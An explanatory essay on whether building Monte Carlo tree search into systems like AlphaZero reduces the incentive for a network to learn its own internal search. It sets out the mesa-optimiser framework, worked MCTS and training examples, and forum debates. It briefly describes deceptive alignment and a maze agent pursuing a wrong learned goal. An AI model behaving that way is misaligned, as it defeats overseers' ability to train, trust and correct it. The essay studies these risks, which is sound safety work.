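# Hard-coded search and learned optimisers: does building in Monte Carlo tree search remove the need for a network to search internally?

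## Tree search, learned networks and learned optimisers

A learned optimiser, or mesa-optimiser, is a trained model that runs its own search, going through possible moves, plans or answers and picking those that score well by some standard represented inside it. If such a search arises, it does so because a model that worked that way did well in training, not because a programmer wrote it. This matters in AI safety because the standard also arises through training, so it may differ from the one the programmers trained for. One proposal for making learned optimisers less likely is to write the search by hand and leave only the scoring to training. The standard example of a hand-written search is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which AlphaZero and other strong programs use to play Go and chess. Judging the proposal requires knowing what counts as an optimiser and how a tree search and a neural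 network divide the work.

### Optimisers, learned and otherwise

Most of the vocabulary comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues' *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possibilities (such as outputs, plans or strategies) for those that score high on an objective function that it explicitly represents. An objective function is a rule that gives each possibility a score. A route planner that compares roads by travel time fits the definition.

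The definition concerns what happens inside a system, not what the system achieves. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle but runs no search; its designer searched among possible caps. Most image classifiers are similar. Training has optimised them to make few errors, but they generally do not optimise anything when they label a photograph.

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights a little at a time in whichever direction lowers the error on the training examples. Gradient descent is therefore an optimiser that searches over possible networks. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimiser, and they call the criterion it applies the base objective. The resulting network may sometimes run an optimisation process itself. Such a network is a mesa-optimiser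 (they use "mesa" as the opposite of "meta"), or learned optimiser, and the criterion its search uses is the mesa-objective, or learned objective.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes a learned optimiser as the whole network running a particular kind of algorithm, not a smaller agent inside it. It gives the example of TreeQN, a game-playing system that works out the value of an action by running a tree search over its own compressed representation of the game. TreeQN's designers built that search in, but the paper conjectures that a sufficiently flexible network could learn something similar through training alone.

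Their toy example of what might go wrong is an agent that learns to navigate mazes. The base objective gives it 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in the training mazes happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn identical scores all the way through training. Now put the agent in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. It may head for the blue door. It may instead find its way, just as competently, to the red objects, in which case its abilities have carried over to the new maze and its objective has not. (It may also simply flounder.)

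Inner alignment is agreement between the learned objective and the base objective, and the agent that seeks red things lacks it. Outer alignment is agreement between the base objective and what the programmers want. If they wanted the agent to get out of the maze, and some of the doors open onto cupboards, then rewarding it for reaching doors was a failure of outer alignment, even if the agent reliably seeks doors.

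The maze also shows how little behaviour reveals about mechanism. An agent with only a reflex for turning towards red would reach the same red objects without ever comparing two routes. Hubinger and colleagues concede that "optimiser" has no general and precise definition, and that this, together with the opacity of neural networks, makes it hard to establish whether a given network is one. They also leave open whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent goal. Whether a network searches is therefore a question about its internals, and the boundary is somewhat blurry. The answer's relevance to safety depends on an assumption that they flag as unproven.

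### How Monte Carlo tree search works

A game such as chess forms a tree. The current position is the root, and each legal move is a branch to a new position with branches of its own. The tree soon becomes far too large to explore in full, so MCTS, which the computer scientist Rémi Coulom named in 2006, grows only a small part of it. *Spatial State-Action Features for General Games* (2022) explains that the search concentrates on regions that look promising so far and explores the rest less, for as many rounds as its budget allows.

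Classical MCTS needed no learned part. The program estimated how good a position was by playing the game out from there with random or semi-random moves and recording the result. *Proof Number Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2023) describes MCTS as a method that requires no evaluation function for positions, only the rules of the game and random numbers. Go programs of this kind reached a strong amateur level, though they relied on hand-made features to choose plausible moves.

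DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero replaced the random play-outs with a neural network. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe one network with two outputs. The policy output gives each move a probability, P, as a first guess at how promising the move is. The value output is a number between -1 and 1 that estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is. Earlier versions of AlphaGo used separate networks for these jobs, which is why people still speak of a policy network and a value network.

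For each move in the tree, the program stores P, along with the number of times the search has visited that move (N) and the average value of the positions found beneath it (Q). Each round of search, called a simulation, has four steps.

1. Selection. Starting at the root, the program takes the move with the highest score, then the highest-scoring move from the position that follows, and so on until it reaches the edge of the tree. The score of a move is

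   Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N)

   where "total visits" adds up the visits to all the moves available in that position and c is a fixed constant.
2. Expansion. The program adds the legal moves from the newly reached position to the tree. Each starts with no visits, a Q of zero and the P that the network assigns to it.
3. Evaluation. The same pass through the network supplies the value of the new position. If the game has ended there, the rules supply the true result instead.
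4. Backup. The program carries this value back up the path to the root. Every move on the path gains one visit, and its Q becomes the average with the new value included. Because the players alternate, the value changes sign at each step: what is good for one is bad for the other.

The selection score adds Q, which records what the search has found so far, to a bonus for moves that have a high P and few visits. Each visit to a move enlarges the denominator and shrinks that move's bonus. The square root grows slowly with every visit to any move, so the bonus of a neglected move grows until the search returns to it. According to Silver and colleagues, the rule at first favours moves with high P and low visit counts, and eventually favours moves with high Q.

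When the search reaches its limit (1,600 simulations per move in AlphaGo Zero's training games), the program uses visit counts to choose a move. In serious play it takes the most visited move, but early in training games it picks at random in proportion to the counts, to vary the games. It then keeps the part of the tree below the chosen move and continues from there.

Averaging values in the backup step was a departure for chess, where the strongest programs had long used minimax, which assumes that each side makes its best reply and passes that one value up the tree. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) extended AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and shogi under the name AlphaZero. They justify keeping the average by arguing that minimax carries the largest of a neural network's spurious errors to the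 top of the subtree, whereas errors averaged over many positions tend to cancel. This argument is reasonable if the errors are scattered, but averaging does not remove an error that the network makes in the same direction across a whole family of positions.

### A worked example

Suppose that the search has two serious moves to choose from, A and B, and that c is 1.5, the value that Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, uses for an AlphaZero-style program. The network's first guess strongly favoured A, with a P of 0.7 against 0.2 for B, and A has had 12 visits to B's 4. But B has turned out better so far: its Q is 0.30, and A's is only 0.10. (The remaining tenth of the probability lies scattered over ten other moves, too thinly for any of them to compete.)

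There have been 16 visits in total, and the square root of 16 is 4. The scores are therefore:

- A: 0.10 + 1.5 × 0.7 × 4 / 13 = 0.42
- B: 0.30 + 1.5 × 0.2 × 4 / 5 = 0.54

The program goes down B, follows the best-scoring replies, and arrives at a new position. The network's estimate for it, from the point of view of the player choosing between A and B, is -0.5. Perhaps the opponent has a strong reply that the first four visits missed. B's average drops from 0.30 to (4 × 0.30 − 0.5) / 5 = 0.14. With 17 visits in total, the square root is now about 4.12:

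- A: 0.10 + 1.5 × 0.7 × 4.12 / 13 = 0.43
- B: 0.14 + 1.5 × 0.2 × 4.12 / 6 = 0.35

So the next simulation goes to A. B had so few visits that one bad leaf lowered its average enough to redirect the search.

If everything the search finds under A keeps averaging 0.10, A gets five visits in a row before B moves ahead again, by 0.375 to 0.374. A then has 17 visits and B has 5. A program that stopped there would play A, the most visited move, even though B still has the higher average. Much of A's lead comes from the network's first guess. With a small budget, the learned policy therefore considerably influences which move the program plays, and Q needs a larger budget to outweigh it.

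### What programmers write and what training supplies

The search procedure is hard-coded. Programmers wrote the selection rule, the averaging, and the step from visit counts to a move, and the program runs this code whenever it has to choose a move. Silver and colleagues also list the knowledge of Go that they gave AlphaGo Zero: the rules, including which moves are legal, what position results from each, when the game ends and how to score it; that the board is a grid; and that rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing important. An automatic tuning procedure set the numerical parameters of the search, such as c, but could not change the form of the search.

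Training sets the network's weights, which determine P and the value estimates. The weights start out random, and training then pushes P towards the visit counts that the search produced and the value estimates towards the final result of the game.

Q is partly hand-coded and partly learned. Hand-written arithmetic computes it as an average, but the values averaged are mostly the network's estimates, except where a simulation reaches the end of a game. In the 2019 vocabulary, MCTS is an optimiser, since it searches over moves for those with a high score, but it is not a learned one. The objective this hard-coded search works towards is still largely learned. The rules define winning, but a search that stops thirty moves before the end of the game has to rank positions by predicted results, and the network learns to make those predictions in training.

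The main body of AlphaGo Zero's larger network was 79 layers deep, which leaves room for a fair amount of intermediate calculation in the single pass that produces P and the value. The design neither requires nor rules out that some of this calculation amounts to a further search.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, Beren Millidge describes this division of labour another way. When a direct optimiser faces a situation x, it searches afresh for the action a that maximises some score(a, x). Millidge's classic example is MCTS, which builds its tree while choosing a single move.

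An amortised optimiser is a function f trained in advance on a large collection of situations paired with good answers. Training adjusts the weights of f so that, on average over the collection, f(x) is as close as possible to the answer paired with x. After training, answering a new situation takes one evaluation of f. The term comes from accounting, because the large effort of collecting the data and training is spread over every later use. A policy network that picks a move in one evaluation is an amortised optimiser of moves.

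With unlimited computation, a direct optimiser would find the best answer, while an amortised one would perfectly model the answers in its training data and so do no better than the data. Millidge thinks this matters for safety because a planner with enough computation can behave in ways that diverge arbitrarily from its past behaviour. An amortised system's behaviour in new situations depends on how well its function generalises, and he expects it to stay closer to what the system did before. He thinks most methods that use direct optimisation combine it with the amortised kind, and that advanced AI will probably do so too, rather than being purely amortised.

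The reason is mostly to reduce computation. A tree with thirty moves at each position has 900 positions after two moves and 810,000 after four. An amortised policy reduces the width of the tree, because the search can start with the few moves that have a high P. An amortised value reduces its depth, because the search can stop and use an estimate instead of playing on to the end. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, then a champion program with a hand-written evaluation, and lost none of their 100 games. Chess programs that used traditional MCTS without a deep network had been much weaker than programs like Stockfish.

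A network also plays much worse without search. The usual measure of playing strength is the Elo scale, on which a 200-point advantage means winning about three games in four. In the AlphaGo Zero experiments, the full program reached 5,185 Elo, while the same network playing its highest-probability move with no tree search reached 3,055. In Braun's recent chess results, the final network scored 1,658 with no search, 2,456 with 100 simulations per move, 2,925 with 1,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. These chess ratings come from matches against Stockfish at fixed search limits, so they are not directly comparable with human ratings or the Go figures. But the weights stayed the same throughout, so the improvement of nearly 1,600 points came from the search, about half of it from the first 100 simulations.

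Millidge says direct optimisation is poorly suited to problems with a very large number of possible actions, a lot of chance, or hidden information. He adds problems with continuous actions, such as steering by any angle, to which MCTS hardly applies. Board games have exact rules, no chance or hidden information, and few enough moves to list, which helps explain why the best-known combinations of learned networks and tree search play them.

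In these terms, the question about learned optimisers is whether training an amortised system will sometimes produce a direct optimiser inside it, because solving a problem outright is occasionally the best way to predict its solution. Millidge says he is quite unsure. He thinks the main obstacle is the architecture, because tree search needs repetition and branching, and a network that makes one pass through a fixed number of layers supports neither well. He also distinguishes search within a single pass from search across several. A language model reads back the text it has produced, so it could in principle carry intermediate results from one pass to the next, and a scratch-pad or an external memory would make that easier.

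## The argument that built-in search makes a learned optimiser less useful

Hubinger and colleagues devote three sentences of their paper to the proposal to write the search by hand and leave only the objective to training. These sentences come at the end of a list of things that might make learned optimisers more or less likely. They reason that the more optimisation the hand-written part does, the less the learned part needs to do. For example, if a task calls for search and the program already runs hard-coded MCTS, a network that also searches should bring less benefit. They claim only that hard-coded search "might" reduce the benefit of learned optimisers and might ease "some" of the problems these optimisers raise.

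"Hard-coded" describes only the search. The goal, meaning the standard the search uses to compare options, still comes largely from training, as it does in AlphaGo Zero.

### Why training might produce a search

The paper gives two main reasons why training might favour a network that searches. One is the variety of situations the network has to handle. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimisation in bits. Each bit halves the remaining candidates, so narrowing 1,024 possible policies down to one takes ten bits. Training can do this optimisation in advance by tuning the network, or the network can do it each time it acts. In 2019, developers usually used far more computation to train a model than to run it, which favoured doing nearly all the optimisation in training and producing a collection of well-tuned heuristics (rules of thumb).

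Heuristics have to work in every situation, while a search only has to find a good action for the current one, which may never have come up in training. Hubinger and colleagues think this is why search does so well in Go, chess and shogi. They argue that a plain DQN agent, a network that scores the available actions and takes the best one with no built-in look-ahead, would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well with a reasonable amount of computation. They therefore use MCTS both as evidence that some tasks call for search and as a way of supplying that search by hand.

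The other reason is compression. Training tends to favour simpler networks, and a search procedure can be a short description of a complicated policy. For a long maze, a general method for solving any maze is shorter to describe than a list of every turn on the way out. A training process with a strong enough preference for short descriptions might therefore find the general method even if it trained on only one maze.

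Built-in search addresses both reasons. It handles each new position as it arises, and because programmers supply the general method, the network does not have to use any of its weights to encode it. But the network still has to evaluate positions, a task that is also varied and compressible. One compact way to evaluate a chess position is to work out what is likely to happen next. The same two reasons could therefore favour search within the network's evaluation, depending on how much work the built-in search leaves undone.

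### The toy model

Hubinger and colleagues express the variety argument as a small formula. Suppose that an environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. The base optimiser has P bits of optimisation to spend, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. It can spend f(x) of them on finding a network that applies x bits of its own optimisation whenever it acts. The rest go into tuning heuristics, and these bits have to stretch over all N situations. The network's own search goes entirely into the situation it is facing. The total optimisation applied to each situation is therefore

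(P − f(x)) / N + x

and the model assumes that training chooses the x that makes this total largest, with f(x) no greater than P.

The paper gives no numbers, so this example assumes P = 1,000, N = 10 and f(x) = x², which makes each extra bit of internal search harder to find than the last. With no internal search, each situation gets 1,000 / 10 = 100 bits. With x = 5, training uses 25 bits to find the search and has 975 left for tuning. Each situation then gets 97.5 bits from tuning and 5 from search, for a total of 102.5. This is the maximum. The total falls to 102.4 at x = 6 and to 100 at x = 10, the same as with no internal search.

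A bit of internal search is worth having as long as it costs fewer than N bits of training, because N bits of training add only one bit to each situation. The benefit of internal search therefore grows quickly with N:

| Kinds of situation (N) | Best x | Total with best x | Total with x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1,000.25 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 50 | 25 | 32.5 | 20 |
| 100 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 10 |

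In the last row, training uses its whole budget on finding a network that searches, and none of it on tuning heuristics. The table also shows the appeal of another remedy in the paper, training each system on a narrow range of tasks to keep N small.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable simplifications. Readers soon challenged these, and much of the early debate is in the comments on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a blog post version of this part of the paper. One commenter asked how many times gradient descent can be said to halve a search space. A suggested answer was to take the fraction of all possible weight settings that do at least as well as the trained network, and count the halvings needed to reach that fraction.

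A more damaging objection concerned f(x), which the model treats as independent of N. The paper justifies this on the grounds that optimisation is a general procedure that looks much the same in any environment. The commenter thought this plainly false for realistic optimisers, which need knowledge of their environment to avoid repeating work that training has already done. Some problems that are very hard in general are easy for a solver that can exploit their particular structure. A co-author conceded that f(x) would vary somewhat, but expected environments to differ more in how much optimisation they require than in how hard it is to find an optimiser. The commenter had the opposite intuition, and they did not resolve the disagreement. If the commenter is right, f(x) rises with N and training favours internal search less than the table suggests.

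Another reader pointed out that different tasks may not need different policies. The language model GPT-2 did well on many tasks with the single policy of predicting text. This overlap lowers the effective N, because tuning for one task also helps with others.

### Adding built-in search to the model

The 2019 paper does not put hard-coded search into the formula. The obvious extension, which is not in the paper, is to give the system h bits of built-in search in every situation:

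(P − f(x)) / N + x + h

With h = 20 and the other numbers as before, a network with no internal search gets a total of 120, and one with x = 5 gets 122.5. The best x is still 5, whatever the value of h, because adding the same amount to every option does not change which is best. Internal search adds 2.5 bits with or without built-in search. So the toy model supports the claim that varied environments favour learned search, but not the claim that built-in search makes learned search less useful. That second claim needs a further premise, and there are at least three candidates.

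Perhaps performance stops improving beyond a certain level. If a total of 102 is enough to do the task perfectly, a network without built-in search reaches it only if x is at least about 2.8. With h = 20, the network has 120 before doing any search of its own, so it needs none. This seems closest to the paper's reasoning, which is about how much optimisation the learned part "needs" to do. It fits tasks that are easy to do perfectly, such as noughts and crosses.

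The argument fits competitive games less well. A program that learns by playing against itself faces an opponent with the same built-in search, so adding search raises the standard it has to meet. If the target rises from 102 to 122 along with h, the network again needs 2.8 bits of its own search. The argument also requires the returns to optimisation to reach zero, not just diminish. If more optimisation always helps a little, the best x remains 5, although the benefit of getting there shrinks and a short or noisy training run may miss it. Even with a hard ceiling, internal search only stops being useful in this model, so something else, such as a preference for simple networks, has to prevent the network from learning it.

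The second candidate is that the two searches find the same things. In the extreme case, the weaker search adds nothing to the stronger, and the larger of x and h replaces their sum:

(P − f(x)) / N + max(x, h)

With h = 20, any internal search below 20 bits is wasted and anything above that loses more than it gains, so the best x is zero. A network with no internal search gets 100 + h, while one that ignores the built-in search and uses 5 bits of its own gets 102.5. Built-in search therefore has no effect on internal search until h passes 2.5, and then eliminates it entirely. Partial overlap reduces internal search without eliminating it. If the built-in search already finds half of what the internal search would, the best x is 2.5 and the benefit falls from 2.5 bits to about 0.6.

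How much the two searches overlap depends on where in the tree the network is evaluating a position. At the root, a network that searches three moves ahead mostly repeats what Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is about to do. But an AlphaZero-style program also calls its network at the edge of the tree in every simulation, and there the same three-move search covers positions that MCTS has not reached. The combined depth is then much closer to the sum of the two search depths than to the larger of them, so there is no strong reason to expect complete overlap. Researchers have found look-ahead inside the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero.

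The remaining possibility is that internal search carries a penalty of its own. A fixed penalty for each bit would discourage internal search just as much in a system with no built-in search, so the penalty has to grow with h. It would if the two searches competed for time, because MCTS can examine fewer positions when the network takes longer over each one. Suppose that each bit of internal search reduces the system's built-in search by 5%. The best x then falls to 2.5 when h = 10 and to zero when h = 20.

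Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to push training towards ready-made heuristics and away from learned optimisers, but the usual training setup does not impose one. A network of fixed size takes the same time to evaluate a position whatever its weights compute, and AlphaGo Zero's training games used a fixed number of simulations per move. Training therefore did not favour networks that calculated less internally. Layers used for look-ahead are unavailable for anything else, but this limitation also applies to a network without a search around it. Running time matters more when developers choose the size of the network, since they may prefer a small, fast one that leaves little room for internal search.

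Each of the three premises will hold for some systems, but whether it holds for a given system depends on the task and the design. The proposal's general argument, that explicit search leaves less for implicit search to do, does not establish any of them.

### Whether heuristics are enough

In a long exchange in the comments, one commenter doubted an earlier step of the argument, the claim that hard tasks require search when the system acts. The commenter argued that search generalises well only if the system can identify its options, predict what each would lead to, and judge how good the results would be. AlphaZero has exact rules for what follows from each move, but a learned optimiser might have nothing so reliable. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which played the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II at a high level, did not use AlphaZero's method, and most of the optimisation seemed to have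 happened during training. The commenter expected that a big enough network with enough training could play chess very well from heuristics alone.

A co-author replied that AlphaZero's network without MCTS played at roughly the level of an International Master, well below the best humans. Neither he nor the commenter had evidence from inside a network, but he suspected that the network already did some search internally and would have to do more to match the full program. The commenter's intuition was that if the present network does contain something like a tree search, a larger one trained in the same way might drop it, because it would have room for enough heuristics to replace the search.

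Another participant offered a counterexample, a two-player game that begins with an empty string. On each turn a player appends A or B, and the game then replaces the string with its SHA-256 hash, a string with no visible relation to the original. After ten turns, the first player wins if the first binary digit of the string is 1. Nobody knows a rule of thumb for distinguishing promising strings from poor ones, so the only apparent way to choose well is to work through the possible continuations, of which there are 1,024 at the start.

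When the game starts from the empty string, there are only 1,023 positions in which a player has to move, so a network could memorise the right choices. The participant also suggested a one-player version that starts from a random string, which rules out memorisation. If the final digits behave like coin tosses, a player who doesn't look ahead wins half the time. A player who tries both options on the last turn wins 75% of the time, losing only if both fail. Looking ahead over the last two turns raises this to about 94%, and over the last three to 99.6%.

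The first commenter accepted the example and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but admitted having no definition of "realistic". The same commenter later wondered whether a network might achieve some accuracy at the one-player game. Limiting the claim this way is reasonable, since most tasks people care about have some patterns that help solve them, and chess certainly does.

The hash game also shows when built-in search can replace internal search and when it cannot. A hand-written search that reaches the end of the game does not need the network, because the rules determine the result. If the search has to stop four turns early in the two-player version, it needs the network to evaluate who is winning. The string gives no clue, so the network can do this reliably only by working through the 16 remaining sequences itself. Internal search then covers the turns that the built-in search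 did not reach. Whether a network could learn to compute SHA-256 repeatedly in a single pass is a separate question. Chess lies somewhere between this game and one that heuristics can master, but the argument alone cannot establish where.

### If the learned objective is wrong

A more basic question in the comments was how it helps to hard-code the search but still learn the objective, if the danger is that the inner objective is wrong. The reply was that the proposal aims only to stop learned optimisers from arising, not to improve their objectives.

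In a follow-up, someone, probably the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, asked whether a learned optimiser must have a learned search or whether a learned objective is enough. Vladimir Mikulik, one of the paper's authors, replied that he thought the main benefit of hard-coding the search was that it gives programmers access to the objective and some control over it. They can train the objective directly towards a goal they have chosen, or require it to take a certain form. If the search is learned too, they would first have to work out which of an enormous number of weights represent the objective. Shah replied that this made sense. Mikulik's answer also appears in *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*.

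Mikulik cautioned that the learned objective might still be badly wrong in situations unlike those in training. KataGo, a Go program with built-in search, has lost games through errors of this sort in its learned evaluation. He also assumed that no further optimiser had arisen inside the learned part, which is the outcome the proposal is supposed to make more likely. If the value network runs its own search, programmers can still read the number it produces, but the standard used to produce it is again somewhere in the weights.

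Even if the network does not search internally, programmers have only limited access to the objective. They can give a value network any position and see its score, which is an advantage over having to find the objective first. But they cannot tell from the weights why it gave that score, or check every position that the search might reach.

### An inner alignment problem under another name?

A system that combines a learned objective with a hand-written search is not a learned optimiser under the paper's definitions, as a co-author confirmed in the comments, so strictly speaking it does not have the inner alignment problem.

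But the failure in the maze with red doors can also happen when the search is hand-written. Suppose programmers write a perfect route-finder, and training supplies only a score for each place the route might end. If that score comes to reward redness, then in a maze with blue doors the program will compute the shortest route to a red object that is not a door, even though no network has searched for anything. The hand-written search even makes the program more dependable at finding a route to the wrong target, because the route-finder works perfectly in any maze, whatever the score rewards.

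Hubinger's later description of inner alignment leaves room for this case. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he described it as the problem of matching the objective a model ends up pursuing to the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. If "the model" means the whole program, including the search, the maze program's objective does not match its loss function. In an exchange with Mikulik, however, he reserved "mesa-optimiser" for systems that mechanically carry out a search. He would probably not apply the term to a bag of heuristics unless they guided some planning process. AlphaZero can fairly be described as learned heuristics guiding a planning process, except that people wrote the planner.

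Others cared less about whether an agent searches internally. Shah asked Mikulik why it mattered, since the argument for risk requires only that an agent's abilities carry over to new situations but its objective does not. Mikulik said elsewhere that he would be happy to give up the claim that trained agents are well described as optimisers. His central claim was that their goals, however one describes them, generally differ from the reward they were trained on. A participant in the discussion of *Formal inner alignment prospectus* likewise wondered whether to define inner alignment separately from learned optimisers.

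*An Observation about Hubinger et al.'s Framework for Learned Optimization* identifies a difficulty with the broader usage. The base objective ranks possible networks, while a learned objective ranks things such as actions or outputs, so it is unclear what a "gap" between them would be. Built-in search eases this difficulty in one respect, because a value network has a stated target, the result of the game. Programmers can compare the network's estimate for a position with what happens when strong players continue from there. The gap is then an ordinary prediction error, which they can measure in any position they think to check.

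Deceptive alignment, the failure that worries Hubinger and colleagues most, is still a reason to keep the narrower definition. A deceptively aligned learned optimiser behaves well in training as a means to some other objective. This requires planning, which a network that only scores positions does not do. A hand-written search could do the planning, but only over what its world model contains, and a tree of chess moves contains nothing about training. If the hand-written search is the only search in the system, the learned objective can be wrong without leading to deception. That reassurance no longer holds if training has produced a second search inside the network.

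## AlphaZero: a network trained to imitate its own search

AlphaZero runs Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) during both training and play, and it trains its network to predict the search's results. The 2019 argument concerns how useful internal search would be to a program that already has MCTS. AlphaZero's training adds a separate incentive for internal search, because a network that could do some of the MCTS computation itself would predict the results better.

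### The training loop

Training starts with random weights and no example games. The program plays against itself, using MCTS to choose the moves for both sides. For every position it stores the visit counts from the search, divided by their total to form a probability distribution, π. When the game ends, the rules determine the result, z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and -1 for a loss, from the perspective of the player to move in that position. For each stored position, π is the target for the policy output, p, and z is the target for the value output, v.

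Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to reduce a single measure of error, the loss:

(z − v)² − Σ π · log p + k · (sum of the squared weights)

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second term is the cross-entropy, which sums −π · log p over the legal moves and is smallest when p equals π. The last term discourages large weights, and k is a small constant.

The program uses the new weights to search in its next games, which supply new targets. Silver and colleagues describe this as a form of policy iteration, a standard method that alternates between improving a policy and evaluating the improved version. MCTS improves the policy by turning the network's first guess into a stronger choice of move, and training then "projects" that stronger policy back into the network. DeepMind (2017) described AlphaGo Zero as its own teacher.

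For chess, Silver and colleagues ran the loop for 44 million games, with 800 simulations per move and 700,000 updates of 4,096 positions each. They also mixed random noise into the network's move probabilities at the root of each tree. Without it, the search might never visit a good move to which the network gave a low probability, and the visit counts could then never correct the mistake.

Later programs still use AlphaZero's two training targets. *MAPLE* (Li, Guei and colleagues, 2026) uses them to train programs for versions of Go and Hex in which players cannot see their opponent's stones. Braun's chess program adds some extra predictions to them.

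### One update

Suppose a position has three legal moves, and the network gives A a probability of 0.6, B 0.3 and C 0.1. The program runs 800 simulations, of which 200 go to A, 560 to B and 40 to C. The policy target is each move's share of the simulations, which is 0.25 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.05 for C. The search therefore ranks B above A, although the network initially gave A the highest probability.

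A network does not produce probabilities directly. It produces an unrestricted number for each move, called a logit, and the program converts these into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. With this conversion, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to each logit is simply p − π:

| Move | Network's p | Target π | Gradient p − π |
|---|---|---|---|
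| A | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.70 | −0.40 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it lowers the logits of A and C and raises that of B. Subtracting the whole gradient from the logits in one step would give probabilities of about 0.44, 0.46 and 0.10, so B would have the highest. The cross-entropy would fall from 1.09 to 0.86. Its minimum is 0.75, reached when p equals π. A real update is much smaller, and it changes the weights, which also determine the network's output in every other position. Training therefore favours changes that improve the network's predictions of the search across many positions.

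The value output is trained on the same position. If v was 0.2 and the player went on to win, the squared error is 0.64, and training raises v. A single game's result is noisy, but over many similar positions the error is smallest when v equals the average result. MCTS chose the moves for both sides in these games, so v comes to predict the result when both players use MCTS.

### What the visit counts represent

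Visit counts record how the search divided its time, so it is not obvious that they make a good target. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that they approximate the solution to a well-defined problem. Let P be the network's probability for each move, q the average value that the search has found for it, and y any candidate set of probabilities. The problem is to find the y that maximises

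Σ q · y − λ · Σ P · log(P / y)

The first sum is the average value of a move drawn from y. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far y has moved from P, which is zero when they are equal. "Regularised" refers to this penalty for moving away. The weight on the penalty is

λ = c · √N / (N + number of moves)

where N is the total number of visits and c is the constant in the MCTS selection rule. As N grows, λ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so the network's first guess matters less and the values found by the search matter more.

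The exact solution is y = λP / (α − q), where α is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives α = q + λP / y, so q + λP / y must have the same value for every move. If y is a move's share of the visits, this expression is in effect the score MCTS uses to select moves. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) interprets the exact solution as the policy that makes all these scores equal. Each visit reduces the bonus of the highest-scoring move, so the search keeps evening out the scores. Grill and colleagues prove that MCTS always selects a move whose share of the visits is no greater than its share in the exact solution (they count one extra visit per move to avoid dividing by zero).

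The three-move example shows the effect of the budget. With c at 1.5, the 800 visits would divide as they did if the search valued B about 0.10 above A and 0.08 above C. Holding those values fixed, the exact solution for different budgets is:

| Simulations | λ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (network's guess) | – | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.200 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| 800 | 0.053 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
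| 12,800 | 0.013 | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.02 |

A real search would also revise its values along the way, which the table ignores.

Visit counts follow the exact solution closely only when there are many more simulations than moves. Grill and colleagues bound the error when the solution stays fixed during the search. With 30 legal moves, a move's share of visits can be off by at most about 0.035 after 800 simulations and 0.36 after 50. A strong new continuation may also need many visits before the counts reflect it. Grill and colleagues therefore built a version of AlphaZero that uses the exact solution instead of the counts. It outperformed the original on Atari video games and continuous control tasks, especially with few simulations.

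The result also applies to selection rules other than AlphaZero's. Replacing the Kullback–Leibler divergence with another measure of distance, the Hellinger divergence, yields the kind of rule used in older versions of MCTS (*Provably Efficient Long-Horizon Exploration in Monte Carlo Tree Search*, 2024).

Some reinforcement learning methods with no built-in search solve the same kind of problem, raising the probability of moves with high estimated values while limiting how far the policy can shift in one step. In AlphaZero, MCTS produces the estimates by looking ahead. MCTS therefore serves as part of the base optimiser during training, because it determines the direction in which gradient descent pushes the policy.

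### Opposing incentives in play and in training

When AlphaZero plays, the search makes up for weaknesses in the network. In the example, the network ranked A above B, but the program would still have played B. If the network had worked out internally that B was better, the search would have needed less computation, but the move would have been the same. Hubinger and colleagues had this substitution in mind when they suggested that built-in search might make learned search less useful.

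This substitution does not reduce the policy part of the training loss, which compares π with p, because the network has to produce p in a single pass without help from the search. In the example, this loss is 1.09 even though the program as a whole found the right move. It would fall if the network could look far enough ahead to find what makes B better.

The policy loss rewards an internal search even if it finds only what MCTS would have found anyway. This undermines one way of completing the 2019 argument, which is that such a search would add nothing to the program's play, so training would not favour it. A larger MCTS budget may even strengthen the incentive, because it moves the target further from the network's first guess.

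A network may learn to predict the search without learning to search internally. The loss depends only on the network's outputs, and in many positions a familiar pattern, such as an undefended queen, is enough to predict which moves the search will visit most. Internal look-ahead would help most where the search shifted to a different move because of one particular line of play several moves deep. Some training methods concentrate on positions where the network predicted the search poorly. Braun draws 70% of training examples with a preference for positions where the search substantially changed the network's probabilities, although he notes that some of these changes are noise or come from outdated targets.

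The network also does far less computation than the search it imitates. A search with 800 simulations evaluates hundreds of positions one after another, while the network makes one pass through a fixed number of layers. At best, it could reproduce a small part of the search, perhaps a few moves along the most likely line.

AlphaGo Zero's training suggests that some kinds of look-ahead are hard to learn. Human beginners soon learn about ladders, sequences of captures that may run across the whole Go board. AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training, which surprised Silver and colleagues. People read a ladder by repeating a simple step many times, which does not suit a network that computes its output in a single pass. This may explain the delay, but the experiments did not establish its cause.

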